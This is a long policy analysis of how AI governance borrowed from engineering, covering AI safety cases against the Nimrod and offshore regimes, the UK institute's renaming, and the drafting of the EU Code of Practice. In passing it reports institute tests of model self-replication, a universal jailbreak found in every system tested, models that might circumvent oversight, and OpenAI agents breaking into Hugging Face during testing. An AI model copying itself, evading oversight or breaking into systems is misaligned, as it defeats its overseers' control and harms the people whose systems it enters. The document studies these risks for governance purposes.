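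Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was "safe anyway" for turning the safety case into a "paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise". In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he added that none of the engineers or aircrew at the Nimrods' home base had taken part, and that the final approval came during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

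On paper the Nimrod case had nearly everything a safety case needs, including an independent adviser. It is a clear example of what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, in the field that the AI researchers were borrowing from. Haddon-Cave listed a dozen faults in military safety cases in general. Writers tended to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of examining why it might not be, auditors looked at process instead of substance, and the finished documents sat on shelves. Lord Cullen had already heard similar complaints in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. One witness, a former railway inspector, said that audits "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom examined whether the safety case was adequate.

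Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable. He wanted the armed forces to write their own instead of buying them from contractors, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", to remind everyone that the job was to manage risk, not assume safety. According to the UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the military aviation regulator set up after the review, the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle. The new name was one of the four it rejected.

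There is no strong evidence that safety cases work, even where they are long established. Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies that suggest a lack of evidence for the effectiveness of safety cases in regulatory oversight. Buhl and colleagues agree that there is little empirical evidence, though they report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective. An AI policy that departs from the engineering version is therefore changing a respected method whose results are largely unmeasured.

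### The proposals for AI

Two papers from 2024 shaped the AI version. Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases*, define a safety case as a "structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm" if a developer deploys it in a particular setting. They focus on catastrophes, which they define as events causing billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Buhl and colleagues also focus on catastrophic risk, though they think safety cases could address other risks.

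Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument, which a developer worried about biological weapons might use like this:

- Inability: the model cannot give a novice useful help with a weapon, even when it tries.
- Control: it could help, but safeguards around it, such as filters and monitoring, would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: it could help, but it reliably doesn't, even without those safeguards.
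- Deference: other AI systems, which the developer has reason to trust, have checked the model and vouch for it.

Buhl and colleagues sketch an inability case for a hypothetical model trained with 10²⁶ operations and available to anyone with a free account. The objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. The argument is that the model falls short of a set of capability red lines. The evidence includes capability tests, reports from outside testers and a forecast of how much users might improve the model after release. The scope includes a buffer for a year of such improvements and for further training that uses over a tenth of the original computing. Once the model exceeds that buffer, the developer has to write a new safety case.

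The red lines themselves need justification. According to Buhl and colleagues, a developer does not make a safety case just by showing that it followed its safety framework. It must also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

They recommend that both companies and regulators use safety cases. Within a company, one team would write the case, another would review it, and senior management would use it to decide on a release or a training run. Regulators could use the same document to judge whether a developer had managed its risks well enough. The alternative, detailed rules, is easier to enforce consistently but requires someone who knows enough to write them. They think safety cases suit frontier AI better because the technology changes quickly, developers know more about it than regulators do, and only a few well-funded companies would bear the cost.

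A regulator could have the power to license, or it could receive safety cases without any formal power to restrict deployment. Buhl and colleagues present the second arrangement as a way to share information and gain experience, with enforcement to follow if future models pose serious risks. They also warn decision-makers not to rely on early safety cases until the methods are more robust.

### Seven components to check for

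Together, the offshore rules, the Nimrod Review and the AI papers treat seven parts as essential, though no single source lists them all. The first three come from the definition. The fourth is a search for counter-evidence, which answers Haddon-Cave's complaint about safety cases that only argue for safety. The fifth is independent review, and QinetiQ's failure shows why somebody has to read the documents. The sixth is acceptance by the regulator, which Barrell called fundamental. The seventh is upkeep, since the system a safety case describes keeps changing.

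| Core component | British offshore regime | Buhl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level claim | Major-accident risks are as low as reasonably practicable | The system is safe enough in its operational context |
| Explicit argument | A demonstration that safety arrangements are adequate | Claims and subclaims, with reasons |
| Evidence | Prescribed details of the installation and its risks | Tests, forecasts, expert judgment, records |
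| Search for counter-evidence | The company considers an independent verifier's reservations and audits its safety system | Separate staff stress-test the case |
| Independent review | The authority assesses every case | A third party or an internal team |
| Power to refuse | No operation without acceptance | One option among several |
| Upkeep | Full review at least every five years; material changes need acceptance | Updates at intervals or after triggers such as a new way round the safeguards |

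The AI proposal keeps the content of a safety case but relaxes the rules about who reviews it. In their summary, Buhl and colleagues describe review by an independent third party as typical, but in the body of the paper they say the reviewer may be internal or external. In their sketch of company practice, an internal team does the review.

### What the policies of 2025 and 2026 ask for

Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their frameworks. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a LessWrong post that compares company policies, describes who reviews what. The table adds the three state laws.

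| Text | What the developer prepares | Who judges it | Who can stop a release under this text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2025 | An "affirmative case" that it has found the main risks from models with misaligned goals and mitigated them to acceptable levels | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, in high-risk cases | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | A response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold | Internal councils | Google |
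| OpenAI's policy, 2025 | An evaluation of the model | An internal Safety Advisory Group, which reports to management and a board committee | OpenAI |
| California and New York | A published safety framework | No outside auditor | The developer |
| Illinois, senate's version | A published safety framework | An independent auditor, for compliance | The developer |

Anthropic's wording comes closest to a safety case. It has a top-level claim (the risks are at acceptable levels) and calls for an explanation, not just a list of tests. But the claim covers one kind of risk, and the people who receive the argument answer to the same company or to a trust with ties to it. They may be conscientious and well informed, but the Ministry of Defence project team also judged its own aircraft, and it wanted the aircraft to keep flying.

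The state laws lack the argument itself. By Buhl and colleagues' test, following a published framework does not amount to a safety case, but the three states do not present their frameworks as safety cases, so this is a different policy and no dilution of this one. (The EU Code of Practice has its own document, the model report, which comes up with the Code's negotiation.)

The policies also tend to take effect late in a model's life. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the California act and the EU Code. Under the framework, OpenAI's processes for assessing and mitigating catastrophic and systemic risk apply to models it has deployed externally, and in some cases to internal models that might circumvent oversight. Offshore, by contrast, the authority comments on a platform's design before anyone builds it.

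### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" and left out much of the method. Their main complaint is that a safety case in aerospace or nuclear power starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service, while the AI version, especially in Clymer and colleagues' paper, mostly justifies a single decision to deploy. They give the example of aircraft, which engineers trust because of the decisions they made during development. The absence of crashes in testing is only one part of the argument.

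Both papers defend safety cases by pointing to their use in safety-critical industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that if the AI version leaves out the techniques those industries rely on, the industries' record no longer supports it.

The criticism fits Clymer and colleagues better than Buhl and colleagues, who want developers to start building the safety case during design and keep it up to date after release. In their example, a developer whose case estimates how often the model refuses harmful requests should track the actual rate and revise the case when it changes. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this discussion but call it brief. It takes up only a single box in the paper, but it contains the component they say is missing.

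Some of their other objections are about how safety cases are built. In one published framework for cyberattack risk, for example, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining why the evidence is enough. They also object to Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that regulators could turn safety case arguments into hard standards, since safety cases exist to avoid fixed rules.

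Clymer and colleagues suggest reviewing "risk cases" alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that they were originally meant to replace safety cases. This objection depends partly on two different proposals having the same name. Haddon-Cave's risk case was a reformed safety case under a more cautious name, and the military regulator's presentation lists only the renaming as rejected. Clymer and colleagues mean a second document arguing that the system is dangerous. Such a document would supply the search for counter-evidence that the Nimrod safety case lacked.

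Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, go further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", replacing established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones that lower safety standards, especially for military uses. They argue from a comparison with nuclear power, where engineers worked to limits on risk that society had accepted, whereas AI companies choose for themselves how much risk is tolerable.

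A regulator, rather than the developer, can set the objective of a safety case. Buhl and colleagues say the regulator typically would in a regulatory setting, but they also allow developers to choose the objective and reviewers to assess that choice. The developer decides what is acceptable under every policy in the second table, so Khlaaf and Myers West's objection is stronger against those policies than against the research proposal.

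Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), specialists in the assurance of critical systems, question how much confidence a safety case can deliver. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, they argue that critical systems need confidence orders of magnitude higher than everyday systems do, and that everyday techniques do not scale to that level. They also worry that AI developers draw the boundary of the system too narrowly and lack theories for predicting its behaviour.

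The objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is a catastrophe rate below 10⁻⁷ per year, which no developer could show from an operating record alone. If catastrophes happen at a constant rate, a record of *T* years without one rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 3/*T* per year, so the record would have to cover about 30 million years. Nearly all the confidence therefore has to come from an argument about why the system behaves as it does. Aircraft engineers can base such an argument on physics and the known failure rates of parts. Buhl and colleagues concede that even developers do not have a comparable understanding of their models, and they expect early cases to use proxies, such as whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability.

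### Sketches, and systems nobody understands

Defenders can reply that the critics are judging drafts. The best-known AI safety cases are research documents, and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute call theirs "sketches" and "templates". Buhl and colleagues say they do not claim their sketch would be sufficient or sound, and that the field will learn to write safety cases by writing them. Leaving a step out of a template also does much less harm than leaving one out when approving an aircraft.

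This defence is sound as long as nobody bases a decision on the sketches. But Feakins and colleagues report that the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, an international research agenda, both define safety cases using papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues. Once companies put the term in their policies, readers who know it from nuclear power may mistake a draft for the finished method.

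Defenders can also argue that the method has to change because the systems are different. Nobody designs a large language model part by part, so an argument from careful design has less evidence to support it. Feakins and colleagues partly agree. They expect many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering to struggle with frontier AI, and they call the evaluations in the AI literature rigorous. Their own example still includes steps a developer could take during training, such as limiting what a model learns about weapons and recording which risks remain and who accepted them.

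Poor understanding is a good reason to look for new kinds of evidence, but it doesn't justify a lower standard. An oil company that could not explain how its platform behaved under pressure would not get its safety case accepted. Buhl and colleagues agree, writing that developers should not deploy sufficiently advanced systems until somebody can produce an adequate safety case for them. A company will find this demanding standard easiest to meet if it alone judges whether the case is adequate.

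Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team told to argue that its model is safe will tend to conclude that it is, as Haddon-Cave found with the Nimrod aircraft. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk gathered throughout development. But the Nimrod safety case took four years and still missed the main danger, so a long effort does not guarantee a sound safety case.

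### Which original?

Safety cases changed once when AI researchers adopted them from engineering and again when companies adopted them from the researchers, so a fidelity score depends on which version counts as the original.

A company might write a full argument with evidence for each of its models, have a separate team attack it, and update it after every significant change. Its own safety committee would review the document, and its board would decide on the release. The company would then have five of the seven components of the offshore regime. It would lack independent review and an outsider's power to refuse, so by that standard this is dilution. But it would have done nearly everything Buhl and colleagues ask for in their account of self-regulation, though they would like it to bring third parties into the review.

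A company's reasons for choosing safety cases are a better guide to whether it has adapted or diluted the method than the test of what was written beforehand, because the written positions conflict. Barrell said in 1992 that the regulator's acceptance was fundamental, and Buhl and colleagues said in 2024 that safety cases could be useful without it. If the company adopted safety cases as an internal discipline for thinking about risk, the 2024 paper is the fair baseline. If it tells the public that it uses the same method as nuclear plants and oil platforms, it has chosen the offshore regime as its standard, under which the company does not decide whether its own case is good enough.

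## The name changed and the work compared: from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute, its body for testing frontier AI, as the AI Security Institute. Most of the work went on as before, whereas with safety cases companies kept the name but dropped parts of the method. The institute gave up one subject, bias and discrimination, and added a team that studies crime. It kept studying whether people could lose control of AI systems, and by late 2026 the Prime Minister was quoting its warnings about this to Parliament.

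### What the minister announced

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name on 14 February 2025. In his speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the institute's scientists were studying whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and how it could undermine human control. He said they were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. He thought the new name fitted what most people would expect such an institute to do.

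On 24 February he explained the change to Parliament twice. In a written statement, he said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

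These descriptions don't quite agree. If the priorities had always been the same, there was no work on bias to stop, but "will not focus" could mean that staff had worked on bias and would now stop. The written statement falls somewhere between. Kyle wrote that the work "doesn't centre on" such questions, so it may still have included them. Neither document gives the number of people who had worked on bias.

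Kyle also added a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and a leading role for the institute in testing models from any country, open or closed. He named partners for the institute, including the National Cyber Security Centre and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. In the statement he presented these partnerships as a plan, but in the letter he described the defence laboratory as an existing collaborator.

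Both documents end with a risk that has little to do with criminals or hostile states. Citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report, Kyle wrote that the danger might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He could have left that paragraph out, and its inclusion suggests he wanted the institute to work on more than crime and hacking.

### What the institute dropped, kept and added

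Two government texts can serve as baselines for the period before the renaming. The *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written for the 2023 summit, sorted the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, with bias, unfairness and disruption to jobs under societal harms, according to *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025). Because that paper was background for a summit and not the institute's work plan, a 2024 government text that Fearnley and Habli also quote is the better baseline. In it the institute counted "future societal harms" among the things that matter for safety, such as psychological impacts, manipulation and persuasion, influence on democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

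| Subject | Before February 2025 | Since then | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Misuse, one of the summit paper's three categories | Named in Kyle's letter; laboratory studies with novices | Kept |
| Cyberattacks | Misuse | Named in Kyle's letter; tests of how long a task models can finish alone | Kept |
| Loss of human control | One of the summit paper's three categories | Self-replication tests; the letter of November 2026 | Kept, and more prominent |
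| Persuasion | On the institute's 2024 list | Political persuasion covered in the report of December 2025 | Kept, at least in part |
| Bias and discrimination | On the institute's 2024 list | Left to other programmes in the department | Dropped |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | No dedicated team | New team with the Home Office | Added |
| Legal power to obtain models | None | None | Unchanged |

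Kyle's "always" is therefore hard to reconcile with the 2024 list. His best defence is that an institute can list a subject as in scope without spending much time on it.

Kyle told Onwurah that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias. But developing remedies is different from testing the newest models before their public release. For example, a new model might mark down applicants with foreign names when employers use it to sift job applications. Before the renaming, the institute's own list gave it a reason to look for that problem, but Kyle's letter did not assign the task to anyone.

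### The record after the renaming

The institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, ten months after the name change. DSIT's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the report as drawing on two years of testing. More than half of that period came before the renaming, so the report is weak evidence of what the institute started afterwards. It is better evidence of continuity, because the institute measured the same things before and after the change.

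Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with access to AI models were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus as those who had only the internet. The length of cyber tasks that models could finish alone was doubling about every eight months. The institute's testers found a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, in every system they tried, but the time they needed rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

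The tests of self-replication are better evidence of the new name's effect, because an institute that had confined itself to criminals and hostile states would have had little reason to run them. They check whether a model can do some of what it would need to do to copy itself across the internet, such as gaining access to new computers. Success rates rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. The institute thought models would still probably fail outside the laboratory, because they struggle to get computing resources and keep access to them, and it had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself unprompted. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* likewise reports that signs of autonomy appeared only under tightly controlled conditions.

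A year later, the institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about control. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), signed the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November. The government published it the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026).

AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. If that continues, models might improve themselves with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also reported that current safety techniques have significant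 limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that by February 2026 the institute's measured doubling time for cyber tasks had fallen from eight months to under five, and that the strongest models released since then were improving faster still.

Burnham used the letter on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, a committee of MPs that questions the Prime Minister. He told it that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point and that humans must always retain control over AI systems. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, a press release, sets out four guardrails for other countries to agree on:

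- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the technology serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" along these lines during Britain's presidency in 2027. The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the group's meeting in Miami.

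Burnham had asked the institute to publish the letter, and he used it the same day to support his own diplomatic plan. Its release was therefore partly political, which is a reason for caution in using it as evidence of the institute's priorities. But the directors signed it and stated their uncertainty in it, and it covers the subject that a shift towards security might have been expected to displace.

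### Critics who saw a narrowing

The trade press took the announcement as a retreat. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that the institute would drop its focus on bias, free speech and "the risks of AI" and turn to cybersecurity and crime. Kyle replied in the same article that the work "won't change". Both were partly wrong. The institute did drop bias, contrary to Kyle's claim, but it kept studying the risks of AI, and free speech does not appear on the 2024 list as Fearnley and Habli quote it.

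AI Now made a different criticism, though people sometimes cite it as the same one. In the organisation's statement on the renaming, its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), was concerned that governments were putting frontier models into military use, where adversaries could exploit their weaknesses or extract sensitive training data. Khlaaf worried that an institute working "under the banner of security" might examine such systems superficially and approve them too early, and wanted evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". Khlaaf did not claim that the institute had abandoned any work.

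The military part of this objection rests on the partnership with the defence laboratory, which Khlaaf took as a sign of a new direction, but Kyle's letter suggests the collaboration was already under way. The industry part is stronger, because Kyle announced a partnership between the government and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, along with the new name. In Munich he also described the institute's testing as based on its partnerships with AI companies.

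An institute in that position can test only what the companies let it test. In September 2026, AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, which the article still called the AI Safety Institute. British law gave the institute no power to require access.

Khlaaf's criticism therefore applies equally to the institute under its old name. The institute had depended on the companies' cooperation from the start, so the renaming did not take away its independence from them.

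### More money and no new powers

On 24 October 2026, a few days before the annual budget, the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV, puts the budget of the American equivalent at about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British figure. That implies a British budget of about $80 million a year, so the new money would be worth roughly two years' funding, though The Straits Times does not give the period it covers. Downing Street's larger figure of £500 million includes cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

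The increase is evidence against the idea that ministers were winding the institute down, but much weaker evidence about the new name. It came after a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had been involved in security incidents during testing, and a government might well have given an AI Safety Institute more money too.

By then, Members of Parliament were asking about the institute's powers and accountability. In a letter of 4 September, published by UK Parliament, a committee chair asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three days later the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that its July request for time with the institute was still unconfirmed after almost two months.

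In November a Commons committee published *Guardrails for Growth*, a report on AI safeguards. According to a summary by SCL, a British society for technology law, the report identifies ten "critical weaknesses", including the lack of any statutory power to access models or independent verification of developers' safety claims. The committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. It praised the institute's expertise, but noted that without legislation its work depends on voluntary cooperation.

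Under the committee's proposal, ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Developers would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access, and a material change in a system would trigger a new assessment.

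This is close to the division of labour on North Sea oil platforms, where the company must make its case to an authority that can refuse it. Under the present arrangement, the institute can test by invitation and publish advice. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that in October it issued technical guidance on gaps in how developers train and evaluate frontier models. A comparison of only the institute's name and subjects would miss this weakness, since neither the old name nor the new one came with any legal force.

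### Whether "safety" had grown too broad

A kinder reading of Kyle's decision is that "safety" had come to mean so many things that people could no longer tell from the name what the institute did.

Fearnley and Habli's paper is the best source for this view, although it does not discuss whether the renaming was wise. They take the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it in 2016 to describe how the meanings of words about harm gradually widen. Vertical creep extends a word to milder cases, and horizontal creep extends it to new kinds of case. In the 1970s "bullying" meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. The word later included single or unintended acts, which is vertical creep, and the behaviour of adults at work or online, which is horizontal creep.

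In engineering, a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. In AI, the word "safety" has expanded to cover less severe harms, such as those to emotional wellbeing, and different kinds of harm, including existential risk and systemic injustice such as biased hiring software. After the 2023 summit, John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's institute for AI ethics, complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

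If that was the problem, dropping bias corrected only part of it. Fearnley and Habli also class loss of control as creep, and Kyle kept it, so by the engineers' standard he did not restore the word's original meaning. His choice is consistent only if one already thinks that AI safety is chiefly about catastrophe, as many researchers do. Others wanted a broader meaning. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, urged the government to adopt an expansive definition of AI safety, and its examples of harm included discriminatory hiring algorithms. By that definition, dropping bias removed part of the substance.

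Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether the widening was progress or a mistake. They attribute it largely to the technology, since AI systems cause kinds of harm that a nuclear plant or a lift does not. They see costs, including conflict between factions of researchers, and benefits, including pressure on everyone to specify which harms they mean. Kyle's letter provided some of that clarity with a short list of what the institute's work should and should not cover. Anyone can now check the work against that list, which was harder when the word was "safety".

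"Security" is also an imperfect fit. Engineers generally use the word for protection against deliberate attack, but a model could escape its developer's control without anyone attacking anything. If people get hurt, that is a safety problem even in the older sense of the word. In a December 2026 press release, Downing Street promised to put "AI safety" at the top of the G20 agenda, relying on the work of an institute whose name had changed from "Safety" to "Security" 22 months earlier.

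### Whether the new name protected the work

It is also possible that the government changed the name so that it could keep everything else the same. That would resemble what Rogers called pseudo-re-invention, except that the benefit here would have been political cover while the American government was turning against the word "safety".

Kyle gave no such motive in the statement or the letter, and the evidence for it is circumstantial. In the same week, Britain declined to sign a declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI at a summit in Paris. In his statement, Kyle praised American companies for leading the way on security risks. He also excluded freedom of speech in all three texts, although it was not on the institute's 2024 list. Ruling out work the institute had not announced makes more sense as reassurance to critics than as a change of plan.

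The American renaming shows what those critics objected to. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In his statement, quoted in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. Yet the centre's new tasks included evaluating AI for national security risks, looking for backdoors in foreign systems, and helping companies write voluntary standards on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical misuse. So the Americans, too, kept testing for dangerous capabilities, though they explained the change in much more hostile terms and had far less money.

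The protective reading fits this sequence, but so does the simpler reading that Kyle meant what he wrote about priorities. Under either, the institute would keep its work on weapons, cyberattacks and control and lose only what was politically awkward or marginal. Its later output would therefore look the same and can't show which reading is right, though internal papers from early 2025 could.

Whether a body has "safety" in its name is a poor predictor of whether it works on bias. In May 2026 the consortium of companies and universities that advised the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. One of its six new task groups covers the bias and limitations of generative tools, and another covers risks and impacts. The American consortium kept, at least on paper, the subject that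 Kyle had ruled out in London. The international network of such institutes had also dropped the word in late 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

By October 2026 the American centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, describes it as a unit that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities. The new name matches an order President Trump signed in September, which tells federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" as far as the law permits (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

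Researchers had long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the order defines "super intelligence" as whatever federal law already counts as artificial intelligence, and that officials have 60 days to propose a possible new definition. For now, the government's term covers even a spam filter, if it meets the statutory definition of AI.

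## A proposal changed in negotiation: the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union took nine months and three public drafts to write its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The drafters explained many of their changes, whereas outsiders have had to guess why Britain renamed its institute. The final text, of 10 July 2025, requires less of developers than the first draft on some points and more on others. It also goes further than the law it interprets, so whether negotiation weakened it depends on which text it is compared with.

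### What the Code is and who wrote it

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on every developer of general-purpose AI models, and further duties on those whose models pose systemic risk, which the act presumes above a set amount of training compute. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to these models' high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale, and can significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

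Article 55 of the act requires these developers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the models secure. The Code specifies who runs the tests and what a risk assessment contains, which the article leaves open. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* traces the Code's legal basis to Article 56, under which a code sets out rules that put the act's requirements into practice.

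The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose AI. The safety and security chapter covers "risks from the most advanced models" (European Commission, 2025) and is relevant to only a few companies. Signing the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the act, and a company that does not sign must still obey the act and show by other means that it does.

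The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI, appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write the Code. Nine of them wrote the safety chapter, published as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. One of the nine, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair of the group whose subjects included outside assessment, reporting and publication. He was also lead author of the 2023 white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, so he helped write rules that took up a proposal he had co-written.

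### Three drafts and a thousand participants

An opening consultation drew 427 submissions by September 2024. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came out on 14 November. Participants had two weeks to complete the Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), which asked for an opinion on every measure and drew 354 replies. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) followed on 19 December and drew 336 replies. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came out on 11 March. The drafters missed the act's 2 May deadline for the final version by ten weeks.

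About 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and workshops, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). AI developers had their own workshops with the chairs from the first round on, and all participants could read the minutes. The chairs presented the draft twice to bodies representing the 27 member states and once to a working group of the European Parliament. Extra workshops for civil society organisations were planned for the last round, when most of the structure was already in place, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

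Better access does not prove greater influence, but the second draft has a box after most commitments explaining what changed and why. In several of them, the drafters attribute a change to developers. These boxes are the best record of what developers wanted, though the drafters summarize the complaints instead of quoting them and do not name any company.

### Four provisions, four texts

The table follows four provisions, and each mark shows how a version compares with the one before it. A "framework" is a company's written policy for managing systemic risk, similar to the voluntary ones many developers already had. A "model report" applies that policy to a single model.

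| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of systemic risks | Signatories "will treat the following as systemic risks": cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | **Clearer.** "Large-scale, illegal discrimination" stays, without intentional misuse. Automated AI research moves under "loss of human oversight" | **Weaker.** Cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation stay. Discrimination moves to a list "for potential consideration" | **Stronger.** The same four, plus any the signatory finds by "compiling a list of risks that could stem from the model" |
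| Outside evaluation | Signatories "will ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" | **Weaker, and clearer.** Only where the signatory cannot show that the model adds no new risk, or "has insufficient relevant internal expertise" | **Stronger.** Outside assessment "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe" | **Clearer.** Outside evaluation unless the model is similarly safe to a compliant one, or the signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator |
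| Publication | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions | **Weaker.** The same, "or similar documents (such as model cards or system cards)" | **Weaker.** "Information relevant to the public understanding of systemic risks", where necessary to assess and mitigate them | **Clearer.** Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary for the same purpose |
| Reports to the AI Office | Model reports "ahead of the decisions they pertain to" | **Weaker** on model reports, due "by the time" of release. **Stronger** on frameworks, due unredacted within five business days | **Merely shorter.** A report on each model, with "justifications of decisions" to release it | **Stronger** on serious incidents, which now have deadlines. Model reports stay due by release |

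The table does not show that the safety chapter also went from 16 commitments in the third draft in March to ten in the final text in July. Some of the cuts merged commitments without removing anything of substance. The third draft had separate commitments to adopt a framework, assess risk throughout a model's life and check that the framework still works. The final text combines these into one commitment and lists the steps under it.

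The drafters made a more doubtful cut when they dropped the second draft's numerical targets, called key performance indicators. One target would have required a company to publish its model report within five days of releasing the model. The third draft replaced the targets with what its drafters called sharpened reporting commitments. This gave developers more freedom in how they comply, but it removed a simple way for the AI Office to detect violations.

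### Discrimination leaves the list

In the first draft, large-scale discrimination was one of six risks that every signatory would have to treat as systemic. The second draft kept it but limited it to harm that arises from a model's own tendencies. This would cover a popular model that ranked job applicants with foreign names lower and was used by thousands of employers, but not a model that one employer had instructed to do so.

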